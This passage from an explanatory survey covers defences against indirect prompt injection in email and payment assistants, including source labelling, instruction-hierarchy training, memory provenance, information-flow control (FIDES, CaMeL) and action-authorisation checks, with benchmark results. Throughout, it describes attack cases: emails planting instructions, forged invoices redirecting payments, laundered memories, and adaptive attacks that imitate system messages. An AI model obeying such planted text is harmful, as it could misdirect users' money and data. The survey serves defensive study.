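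*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version Google tried for email, in which software inserted a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. Summaries stayed mostly as good as before. The defence worked mainly by breaking up the words that set off an attack, and it seems to have done less to show the model where the text came from.

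Spotlighting was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with adaptive attacks. They measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% with an automated search that adapted to the defence. Participants in their contest found another 265 successful attacks.

In a smaller test with more realistic documents, *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) planted instructions in 122 extracts from company filings, regulations, medical abstracts and similar texts, matching their professional language. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 25.4% of the planted instructions with no defence and 18.9% with spotlighting, which did not reduce utility. After correction for the seven defences compared, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

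### Training a model to rank its sources

Symbols help only if the model acts on them, which it can learn to do from examples. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked the developer's message first, then the user's, then the model's own output, and tool returns last. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both conflicting and compatible instructions. When instructions conflicted, the target answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts placed at different levels, and trained the model to follow every part.

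The trained model resisted many more attacks, including types it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests. The researchers assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in a tool return. This is too strict for a connected account, because users do ask assistants to follow the steps in an accountant's email. Later work ranks instructions more finely. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and penalises some violations more heavily than others.

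*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two levels, prompt and data, but makes the boundary between them harder to fake. Its software separates the two with reserved tokens and deletes anything resembling those tokens from incoming data. The researchers then trained the model on examples in which the data contained extra instructions and the answer ignored them. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that used the model's internal calculations to choose its wording still worked 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

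*SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of answers instead. For an input x that contains a planted instruction, the good answer, y₁, does the user's task and the bad answer, y₂, does the attacker's. Training lowers this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the original model's probability. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the good answer's probability and halving the bad one's would cut the loss to 0.22.

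The original report gave a success rate of 8% for the strongest attack tested, with no loss of utility. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found a serious loss of utility when they trained larger models and gave them tools. The planted instruction always came last in the training data, so the models learned to ignore the last instruction, which in agent tasks was often the user's own request. One model returned an empty reply when asked to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment.

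A 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks before training, but only 15.5% after training with planted instructions only at the end. When the researchers put about half of the planted instructions at the start, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. This change did not help against attackers who adapted. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ and in 96% against Meta-SecAlign, often by making planted text resemble a system message. The likely explanation comes from Ye and colleagues' study of role tags, which found that the way text sounded could outweigh its tag.

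### A label inside the network

An attacker can imitate the tone of a user or a system message, but cannot change a number that the mail software attaches to each token. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, built a network that uses such a number directly. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers give every token one of four origin classes, which they call rings:

| Ring | Source | Intended treatment |
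|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's instructions | Always obey |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output | Build on it |
| 2 | The user, and content that the developer has chosen to trust | Treat as the task and its material |
| 3 | Outside content | Suppress |

The label enters the network in two places. Zhang, Huang and Gu add a second list of numbers, the origin embedding, to the list that represents each token. Every token in a ring gets the same origin embedding, and the network learns how large this addition should be.

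The second change affects attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. The ordinary score for token i reading token j depends only on their contents. The new version adds a term for their origins:

score(i, j) = h_i·h_j / √d + b(r_i, r_j)

Here h_i and h_j are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens at that point, d is the length of each list, and r_i and r_j are the tokens' rings. The term b comes from a table of 16 learned numbers, one for each pair of rings. All layers share this table. Its values start at zero for most pairs and strongly negative for pairs where Ring 1 or Ring 2 tokens read Ring 3 tokens.

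The network converts scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the model is writing a summary and can read only three earlier tokens. With b = −4 for outside text, the shares change like this:

| Token being read | Score without b | Share without b | Score with b | Share with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the user's request | 2 | 24.5% | 2 | 70.5% |
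| From the model's own output | 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 25.9% |
| From an outside email | 3 | 66.5% | −1 | 3.5% |

Long messages need a stronger penalty. If an eight-token request and a 1,000-token email had equal scores before the penalty, b = −4 would still leave the email about 70% of the attention, while b = −8 would leave it 4%.

The researchers adapted four small open models in two stages, training them first on 105,000 general examples with ring labels and then on 60,200 examples that taught them to suppress Ring 3. They tested the models on new examples of the kind used in training (SEP) and on three unfamiliar sets, two of classification tasks and one of math problems. To measure general ability, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare each model's answers to 805 ordinary requests with those of the original model. A score of 50% means the answers were equally good.

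| Base model | SEP | PI-Attack (classification) | DataSentinel (classification) | Math-Tutor | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 40.2% → 0.5% | 33.8% → 0.05% | 84.5% → 0% | 3.3% → 0% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32.5% → 0.7% | 21.3% → 0.03% | 24.1% → 0% | 17.2% → 0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% → 0.6% | 34.8% → 0% | 84.5% → 0% | 10.9% → 0% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% → 0.7% | 43.6% → 0.03% | 51.7% → 0% | 35.9% → 0% | 42.7% |

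The first four result columns give attack success rates before and after the change. Most of the protection came from b. When the researchers set b to zero in the finished LLaMA model, 72.0% of attacks on SEP succeeded. Skipping the first stage of training left attack success rates low but ruined the model's general answers, which the judge preferred only 28.7% of the time.

Zhang, Huang and Gu also ran a white-box test, in which the attacker has full access to the model's weights. They used two existing methods to optimise planted text against LLaMA, with 2,000 steps for each. The attacks succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time against the defended model, compared with 50.7% and 48.4% against the original. The paper's text gives 0.87% for the second method, not the 1.56% in its table, and doesn't explain the difference. These results are impressive, but neither method was designed to target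 the rings, and Nasr and colleagues warn that general-purpose attacks often miss a defence's particular weakness.

### What suppression does to a summary

The tests don't cover summarising an outside email, which is a basic mail task. In the training data and the SEP test, the researchers put only the planted instruction in Ring 3 and left the rest of the document in Ring 2, so the label itself identified the attack. Mail software can identify an email as coming from outside, but it usually can't identify which sentence in it is hostile.

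A developer would have to put the whole email in either Ring 2, where no penalty would apply to a planted instruction, or Ring 3, where the penalty would apply equally to the instruction and to the appointment date the user wanted. Because b is the same for both, it cannot shift attention from one to the other. If the date had 1.6 times the instruction's share of attention before the penalty, it would still have 1.6 times the share afterwards, though both shares would be much smaller.

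A summary would therefore probably suffer, although the paper doesn't measure by how much. The 805 requests in its utility test are general and show little about reading outside content. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate Ring 3 content as fully as it suppresses attacks. They suggest splitting retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted rings, or suppressing them less and adding a detector. Most personal mail comes from outside and is worth reading, so deciding which ring it belongs in would still be hard.

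### What signatures and health records certify

Labels are only as reliable as the evidence behind them, and some of that evidence exists before a model reads anything. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server signs the message's body and selected headers with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature with the matching public key, which the sending domain publishes.

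A valid DKIM signature identifies a domain, such as a company's or a mail provider's, but usually not a person. Mail from everyone with an account at a large provider carries the same domain's signature. A criminal can register a domain and sign fraudulent mail with it, and mail from a hijacked account carries a genuine signature. The signing domain can also differ from the one in the "From" line. A companion system, DMARC, checks whether the "From" domain matches a domain that DKIM or another mail check has authenticated.

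A digital signature on a document such as a PDF can identify the signer by name, because a certificate links the signer's key to that name. This link is only as reliable as the certificate issuer's identity checks. A scanned image of a handwritten signature does not verify who signed the document, because anyone can paste the image into another file.

Health software often exchanges data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which has a record type named Provenance for describing where another entry, such as a medication or a test result, came from. A Provenance record points to that entry, names the people, organisations or devices involved and their roles, and can list the earlier material the entry came from. It can include a digital signature, but the standard doesn't require one, and an unsigned record is only a statement by the system that wrote it.

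| Evidence | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid DKIM signature | A holder of the domain's key signed the message, and the signed parts have not changed | Who typed it, whether someone hijacked the account, and whether it is true |
| Digital signature on a document | A holder of the key signed this exact version | Whether the signer had the authority to make the statement, and whether it is true |
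| FHIR Provenance record without a signature | Nothing cryptographic; it records the system's account of an entry's history | Whether that account is complete and correct |
| FHIR Provenance record with a valid signature | A holder of the key signed the content that the signature covers | Whether the clinical information is right |

Provenance records could still be very useful to a patient's assistant, because links to earlier entries would show when matching diagnoses from several clinics are copies of a single diagnosis. This works only if each clinic creates the records, the portal releases them, and the assistant's software keeps them when it turns the entries into text.

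### One email with three writers

Most evidence of where an email came from applies to the whole message, but a message can contain several people's words. Suppose a colleague forwards the user a thread about a caterer. The colleague adds a note at the top asking the user to settle the bill today. In the message below it, sent last week, the user told the colleague to pay the deposit once the contract was signed. In the message at the bottom, someone at an unknown address wrote that the caterer had changed banks.

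The email has a valid DKIM signature from the colleague's company. The signature covers all three passages, but it is evidence only that the company's server sent them today.

| Passage | What software can establish | How the assistant could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague's note | The company's server sent it | As a request from the colleague, within whatever the user has delegated |
| The quotation from the user | A matching message in the Sent folder would show that the user's account sent it | As a record of what the user told the colleague last week |
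| The quotation from the stranger | The forwarded email contains it | As an unconfirmed claim about a bank account |

Any single label for the email would be wrong. If the software labelled everything "colleague", the stranger's bank details would gain a colleague's credibility. Labelling everything "outside" would be safer, but would discard a genuine request from a colleague. The label "user" would be worst, because it would present the stranger's message as the user's own words.

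To label each passage, software must find where one writer stops and the next begins. Mail programs mark quotations with indentation or a line naming the earlier sender, but anyone can type those, as in the forged quotations that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is safer to label a quotation as the user's only if it matches a message in the Sent folder. Otherwise, it should get no more trust than the least trusted person who could have written or altered it. If a colleague's email quotes the user and the quotation has no match, it would count as the colleague's claim about what the user wrote.

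An assistant can misread even a verified quotation. The user's message, sent a week ago, told the colleague to pay the deposit once the contract was signed. An assistant that saw only the label "user" might treat the message as a current instruction to itself and pay the deposit before the contract was signed. A useful label would also record the date and the intended recipient.

The same problem gets worse when an assistant searches a mailbox. If the search tool returns ten messages in one block labeled "mail", that label covers at least ten pieces of writing, possibly by dozens of people.

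### Labels that disappear in a summary

Even careful source labels can be lost when a model rewrites the text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page recommending a procedure and saves it to memory as the user's usual procedure. In a later task, the agent finds the note and acts on it.

For all six small open models used to write memories, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories in tests based on AgentDojo presented outside content as something like the user's history. With Qwen2.5-14B, unauthorised actions followed in 49% of the AgentDojo cases and 93.3% of the cases that the researchers wrote themselves. Searching the saved text for suspicious wording was unreliable because summarising tends to remove that wording.

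Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose a rule for memories built from several sources:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

The rule applies to each claim in a memory separately. Suppose an assistant saves the note "Pay the caterer's deposit to the new account". If the user supplied the instruction to pay the deposit and a stranger supplied the account, the account keeps the stranger's low rank while the rest of the note keeps the user's. Only a recorded event outside the model, such as the user confirming the account on screen, can raise a claim's rank.

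The ranks have to be stored in a separate record that the model cannot write to. If they were part of the note, an attacker could include the words "confirmed by the user" in an email and hope the summary kept them. In the researchers' tests, software that used these ranks to block actions let no unauthorised high-risk action through. That result assumes every rank was correct, and mislabelled content would break the protection.

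Turning off the memory feature would not remove the problem, because software also summarises long conversations, a step known as compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), which studied coding agents, points out that a memory feature can reject a doubtful item, whereas a compaction summary has to process everything in the conversation. A long session about a user's mail could therefore lose its labels within an afternoon.

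*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* cites research in which models writing memories recorded permissions that nobody had given, even in ordinary use with no attacker. It also cites Yedidel Louck's proof that, if summarising can disguise both a memory's content and its recorded chain of derivation, no defence can reliably recover a lost origin from either. The software has to attach the origin when it writes the memory.

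Records of origin also need protection from later changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do, few of which report protecting their records against tampering. It also distinguishes content that influenced a decision from content that supported it. A log might correctly show that an assistant paid a caterer because of a saved note, but the note could be false.

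### Who may say what about whom

A label can settle who may give the assistant orders, but not whether a statement is true. The earlier experiments on false search results suggested this, since reliability labels barely changed how often models repeated them. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested the problem more directly with software packages. Each agent had to choose between two packages, and the publisher of one had falsely written that the other was no longer maintained or had some similar problem. The publisher was genuine and gave no instruction.

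With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent accepted the false claim in all 72 cases. Rewriting each description as a statement by its named publisher did not change the count. The agent repeated who had made the claim and then reasoned as if it were a fact. Adding a warning that nobody had checked such statements reduced the count to 51.

A valid signature did little better, as the claim succeeded in 69 of 72 cases with one attached. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, though it proved only that the publisher had published the package. An assistant could make the same mistake by treating a DKIM-authenticated email about a new bank account as proof that the account belongs to the caterer.

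Louck, Dvir and Stulman propose checking what they call standing, meaning whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim about a particular subject:

a claim is admissible if the speaker is its subject, or if the speaker is on the list of authorities for that kind of claim

A publisher is allowed to describe its own package but not to declare a competitor's package abandoned. Software can often apply this rule by comparing two names, without checking whether the package really is abandoned. Someone still has to write the list of authorities, and a language model has to work out who each sentence is about, which introduces errors.

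The check flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of honest descriptions. Removing the flagged sentence and letting the agent choose again stopped 130 of 131 attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. Results were weaker on 13 other models, where the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions and 10.3% of those successes remained after the sentence was removed.

The tests didn't cover email, but the idea would carry over to parts of it. A department head has the authority to approve the department's refunds, and a clinic has the authority to set its appointment times. The stranger in the forwarded thread has no authority to announce the caterer's bank details. If the same announcement came from the caterer's own hijacked account, it would pass, because the caterer would appear to be giving its own details.

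An honest mistake, such as a clinic's reminder that gives the wrong date, would also have a correct label and a valid signature and pass a check for standing.

Some defences may even protect such errors. Pai's PARSE system rewrites documents to remove hidden instructions. Its full name includes the words "provenance-aware", but it scores each sentence by its wording and has no record of who wrote it. To keep documents useful, it extracts the facts first and checks that the rewritten version still contains them, so it would try to preserve a wrong dose in a medical record. Pai's medical tests used research abstracts, so they don't show how the system would handle a patient's file.

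Filtering content by its source's standing can also remove true information. A friend who emails to say that the user's flight has been cancelled has no standing to speak for the airline, but may well have seen the departures board. The assistant should keep the friend's statement, show the user who wrote it, and check the flight with the airline.

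## Limits enforced outside the model

Labels and training make an assistant less likely to obey a stranger's email, but attackers who adapt still get past most of these defenses. Other designs use ordinary software to restrict what can happen when an email does fool the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats indirect prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. For example, an attacker who can't pay bills from the user's account can send an email that tricks the assistant into paying one.

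### Fewer permissions

The simplest limit is to take away tools that the request doesn't need. In a defence called Tool Filter, a model reads the user's request and chooses the necessary tools before it sees any outside content, and the software withholds the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tool Filter cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 152 to 20 in AgentDojo, the benchmark with a simulated mailbox, calendar and bank. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) reports a similar drop with the open model gpt-oss-120b, where the success rate of the strongest attack tested fell from 26.5% to 5.7%. The model completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

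Tool Filter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task requires. An assistant that pays a bill needs the payment tool, and permission to use that tool doesn't determine who should get the money. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) gives a redirected payout account as an example of an attacker's possible goal. The paper treats the model as an untrusted planner whose proposals must pass a fixed check in outside software before they reach payment and mail tools.

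### A reader that cannot act

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the assistant into two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but untrusted text goes only to the reader, which has no tools. Software stores each email in a named variable, and the planner uses that name in place of the email's text.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, uses the reader to summarise them, and passes the summary to the mail tool in a second variable. The planner never processes the text in either variable. An instruction hidden in an email could change what the reader writes, but the reader can only produce text, so it can't forward the mailbox to a stranger.

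The reader can still produce bad text. Costa et al. point out that an email could make the reader return an empty summary, which the planner would then send to the colleague.

Some requests also require the planner to learn what a message contains. To handle "if anyone has asked for a meeting, add it to my calendar", the planner has to know whether anyone has asked. Costa and colleagues let the planner require an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Software enforces the form, and a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader store the meeting's details in another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. An attacker could still change a no to a yes and get a fake meeting onto the calendar.

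### Labels that follow each value

Information-flow control goes further by tracking which values derive from untrusted content and restricting where they may go. In the version that Costa and colleagues use, each value has two labels. Its integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its confidentiality label lists the people allowed to read it. When software or a model combines values x and y to make z, the labels combine too:

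- integrity: z is untrusted if x or y is untrusted
- confidentiality: readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, the user and a doctor may read one email, and the user and a plumber may read another. Only the user may read a summary of both.

The planner's conversation also has labels. Once untrusted text enters it, everything the planner then proposes is untrusted, even if the text had no effect. The rule is cautious because software can't reliably determine which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output.

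Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its details are trusted.
- Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second rule limits the damage from a successful attack but doesn't prevent one. An attacker could still trigger an unwanted message, as long as the recipient was entitled to read its contents.

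### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes the whole plan before any outside content arrives:

1. From the user's request alone, the planner writes a plan as computer code.
2. Software runs the plan and keeps untrusted tool returns in variables. A separate reader extracts what the plan needs from them.
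3. Every value carries its labels with it, including values the reader extracts.
4. The software checks each tool call against the policy before running it.

An email can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, because the plan doesn't depend on what the tools return. For the same reason, CaMeL does badly on requests whose steps depend on what a message contains.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time:

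1. The conversation starts with the user's request and is trusted.
2. When a tool returns data, the software compares the label of each part with the conversation's label. It shows the planner the parts that would not make the conversation less trusted, and hides the others in variables.
3. The planner can pass a variable to a tool, question the reader about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the conversation untrusted from then on.
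4. The software checks each proposed tool call. If the call breaks the policy, the software stops it and informs the planner, which can try another way.

A FIDES planner can therefore read a message when it has to, but afterwards it can no longer take consequential actions without help.

### "Pay the invoice from my plumber"

Suppose the user's bank has a saved account for the plumber, ending in 4417. An email in the plumber's name asks for $180 and gives an account ending in 9026. With FIDES, the account number would travel like this:

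| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the assistant to pay the invoice | The request is trusted |
| 2 | A search returns the email, and the software hides its text in a variable | The text is untrusted |
| 3 | The reader extracts the amount and the account number into two more variables | Both are untrusted, because they came from the email |
| 4 | The planner proposes a payment using those two variables, without having seen their contents | The decision to pay is trusted, but the account and the amount are not |
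| 5 | The software checks the proposed payment | The result depends on the policy |

The policy that Costa and colleagues used for payments in their tests would allow this payment. It checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted and ignored the labels on the payment details. The planner decided to pay because the user had asked it to, so $180 would go to the account ending in 9026.

Their stricter rule for consequential actions combines all three labels:

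T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means "combine". If any of the combined labels is untrusted, the result is untrusted, so the software stops the payment. But this rule would also stop a payment to the saved account, because the amount still comes from the email.

A more practical policy would set a separate requirement for each detail. FIDES already allows this for messages, where the recipient has to be trusted but the text may come from an untrusted source. For bills, the developer could require the account to belong to one of the user's saved payees and accept an amount from the email up to a limit, such as $500. An ordinary $180 invoice would then go through without questions, and the one with the new account number would stop at step 5. If somebody forged an invoice but kept the saved account, the money would go to the real plumber, who could return it.

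If the plumber really has changed banks, the email still carries the same labels as a forgery, so the software stops this payment too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof shows why a cleverer rule using the same evidence wouldn't help. The user has to call the plumber on a number they already had, not the one in the email, and then update the saved account. That might take ten minutes and delay the payment by a day, but later invoices then go through as before. A first payment to any new plumber involves the same call and delay. A business with 200 suppliers, a tenth of whom change banks each year, would need to make 20 such calls a year.

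The user could skip the call and approve the new account based on the email alone, but that would remove the protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader kind of approval, in which the user endorses a whole message and the software then treats it as trusted. An email listing ten tasks would then need one endorsement instead of ten approvals. This works poorly for the invoice, because if the email came from the plumber's hijacked account, a user who endorsed it because the sender was correct would also endorse the criminal's account number. The user might also endorse text they never saw, since, as Chang and colleagues note, the screen may not show everything the assistant received.

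### What the guarantee covers

Information-flow control blocks any tool call that violates its policy. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the planted text doesn't weaken it. It holds only if the labels are correct, the policy is suitable, and the user, planner and tools are trustworthy.

The assumption that labels are correct is hard to meet. For their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer labelling a real mailbox doesn't know which fields attacks will use.

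The guarantee also has gaps that matter for personal accounts:

- FIDES normally checks tool calls but not the answers it displays. EchoLeak got data out through an image address in Copilot's answer. To block that route, a developer would have to apply the policy to answers as well, which the design allows.
- An outsider may learn something from the actions themselves. If an assistant cancels the plumber's visit only when the user has a hospital appointment, a plumber who knew this could guess the reason, although no private text had moved.
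- A false summary breaks no flow rule. If the reader wrongly reports that the plumber's account has changed, the user may make the payment by hand, with no tool call for the software to check.

AgentDojo includes a mild version of the last problem, an attack that only tries to make the assistant praise a travel destination. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this, but they point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, which the software could show to the user. Refusing to display any untrusted text would make the assistant useless for reading mail.

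### What the protection costs

With its policy in force, FIDES stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues tried. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but when the researchers examined them, none was a real one. The share of legitimate tasks completed, with no attack under way, fell by very different amounts:

| AgentDojo section | GPT-4o, undefended | GPT-4o with FIDES | o1, undefended | o1 with FIDES |
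|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

The paper's main claim is that FIDES with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, completes 16% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of policy. The task completion rate of FIDES with o1 was 5.5 to 40 percentage points lower than that of an undefended assistant.

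Much of the loss in banking was intended, because in 43.8% of the banking tasks the planner has to see untrusted data to choose its next step, for example when a file contains the details of a bill. Only 5% of the Workspace tasks are like this, which helps explain why the loss was smaller for mail and calendar work. Both models are now old, and the stronger one lost less in every section, so current models may lose even less.

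Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom helped build FIDES, argue that comparisons like this one are unfair because the defended assistant has to finish without help, whereas a real assistant without such a defence would ask for approval before each consequential action. They therefore counted approvals. With the model o3-mini, a basic assistant needed 48.2 approvals on average across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. Their own design, Prudentia, tells the planner the policy so that it can plan around it. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic assistant.

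These counts come from runs without attacks. The claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo rests on the assumption that the user reviews each approval request and refuses every malicious one, so security still depends partly on the user's attention.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL independently in *AttriGuard*, comparing it with their own defence. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL. With CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.0% of legitimate tasks, down from 57.6% without a defence, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 37.0%, down from 59.8%. The average Gemini task took 165 seconds, up from 11.

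### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Other recent defences give up the firm guarantee to try to keep the assistant more useful. Yu and colleagues reduce what the model reads. Before a tool call, their software prompts the model to specify what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. When the tool returns, a model extracts only the data that fits that description. A request for an email address would bring back the address but not the free-text comments stored beside it, where an attacker might have planted an instruction.

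A summary needs the whole text, so the software has a second check for long passages. It gives the passage to a model and monitors whether the model tries to call a tool. If so, a model removes the part of the passage that caused the attempt.

For the invoice, this defence would extract an account number in the correct format and pass it on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a similar example, in which a planted record gives the wrong payment address for a "Doctor John". The assistant calls the correct tool with that address, and nothing looks out of place.

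### Asking what caused an action

AttriGuard tries to establish why the assistant proposed a tool call. Each time the assistant proposes one, the software does the following:

1. A model rewrites the outside text to weaken its power to command. It turns structured data into plain prose and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it.
2. The assistant chooses its next step again, with the same request and the same earlier actions but with the rewritten text.
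3. If an equivalent call appears in the second run, the software carries out the original one. A separate model judges near matches.
4. If no equivalent appears, the software blocks the call and reminds the assistant of the user's task.

Rewriting the email should neutralize an order to forward the inbox but preserve a meeting time. It would probably also preserve an account number as a fact, so both runs would pay the account ending in 9026. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine a critical detail, and "pay the invoice" comes close to that.

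A more general objection to judging actions by their causes is that legitimate actions can also depend heavily on tool returns. Suppose one user types the plumber's account number into the request, and another asks the assistant to look it up in a trusted contact list. Both have authorised the same payment, but the second payment depends much more on a tool return. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tests this situation by changing only the source of one required value while keeping the authority, the action and its effect fixed. The signal it studies is computed by removing each source in turn and measuring how much the proposed action depended on it. An action with more support from untrusted text looks more like an attack, so legitimate work can trigger the alarm.

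This objection applies most strongly to methods that remove a source. AttriGuard leaves the facts in place, so an ordinary lookup should still pass, but it raises some false alarms. With Llama 3.3 70B, completion of AgentDojo's travel tasks fell by about 20%. The AttriGuard paper attributes this mainly to the model's inconsistency between runs on long tasks.

### Deciding whether the user authorised it

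*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes what prompted an action from what authorises it. Its system, SARA, lets outside text reach the assistant and influence its plans. A separate, isolated model checks whether the text suggests any action, and the software keeps the result for the rest of the task. When the assistant later proposes an action with an outside effect, SARA looks for support in the user's request and in the results of earlier authorised steps.

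In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search returns the file's identifier, along with a planted request to send a copy to somebody else. SARA should allow the identifier, because it fills in a detail of the user's request, and block the extra copy, because it would add a new recipient. SARA also doesn't treat an address as authorized just because it reappears later in the assistant's own history.

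The plumber's new account number could be treated as either a missing detail or a new recipient. It looks like a missing detail because the user authorised a payment to the plumber and the assistant needs an account number to make it. But if the number belongs to a criminal, the payment would also go to a new recipient.

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bill as its main example. The bill contains the correct account and a planted instruction to pay an extra "service fee" to a different one. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same bill, so neither a list of permitted tools nor a label on the bill can distinguish them.

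SIEVE first draws up a graph of the tool calls it expects and where each detail should come from. If a proposed call matches the graph exactly, it runs at once. Otherwise, the software calculates a score:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Each quantity is between 0 and 1, and a model judges necessity. SIEVE approves the action at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between.

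These weights give surprisingly little importance to risk. SIEVE rates a money transfer at the maximum risk of 1. If the payment to the plumber scored 0.9 for relevance, 1 for necessity and 0.5 for source reliability, the total would be:

0.09 + 0.70 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.84

The software would make the payment without asking the user. A tool's risk rating can lower the score by no more than 0.1, however dangerous the tool is, so the score depends almost entirely on a model's opinion of whether the action is necessary. A developer could fix this with a rule that payments to new accounts always require the user's approval.

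### Labels that survive a handover

Labels can get lost when several agents share the work, or when software turns an image or encoded file into text. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions hidden in an email image. A filter that reads only the email's text misses them because they become readable only when a later tool decodes the image. One agent may then pass the decoded instructions to another as ordinary work.

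In this design, the software that connects agents to tools labels untrusted content when it is decoded and signs the label with a secret key. It also keeps its own record of which untrusted content has entered each agent's conversation. Before a critical action, it checks that record instead of relying on labels the agents present. An agent under an attacker's control therefore can't get approval by showing a valid label from other, trusted data.

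The design treats software that reads text from scanned pages as a decoding tool. If the plumber sent a scanned invoice, its account number would be untrusted and the payment would stop, even if the invoice was genuine. The design also includes an audited way to mark content as trusted. With it, the share of legitimate tasks completed in the researchers' tests rose from 67% to 100%.

### Results and adaptive attacks

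The next table compares the defences. Each arrow points from the undefended result to the defended one, and the utility figures come from runs without attacks.

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Utility | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 successes → 0 | 70.0–98.8% → 41.0–59.0%, depending on the section | Not in these tests |
| CaMeL, tested by He and colleagues | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 38.0% | Not in these tests |
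| Parsing tool returns | AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b, strongest attack | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% | No, fixed attacks only |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | Yes: 6.6% with up to 200 attempts per case |
| SIEVE | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 0.3% | 89.7% → 87.6% | No |
| SIEVE | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% | Yes, one rewrite per attack: 7.5% |
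| Signed labels at decoding | The researchers' own test system, 24 planted texts | 100% → 0% | 67% with the defence, 100% with audited approvals | The paper calls its planted texts adaptive |
| SARA | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | At most 0.63% with the defence | "Competitive", with no figure in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |

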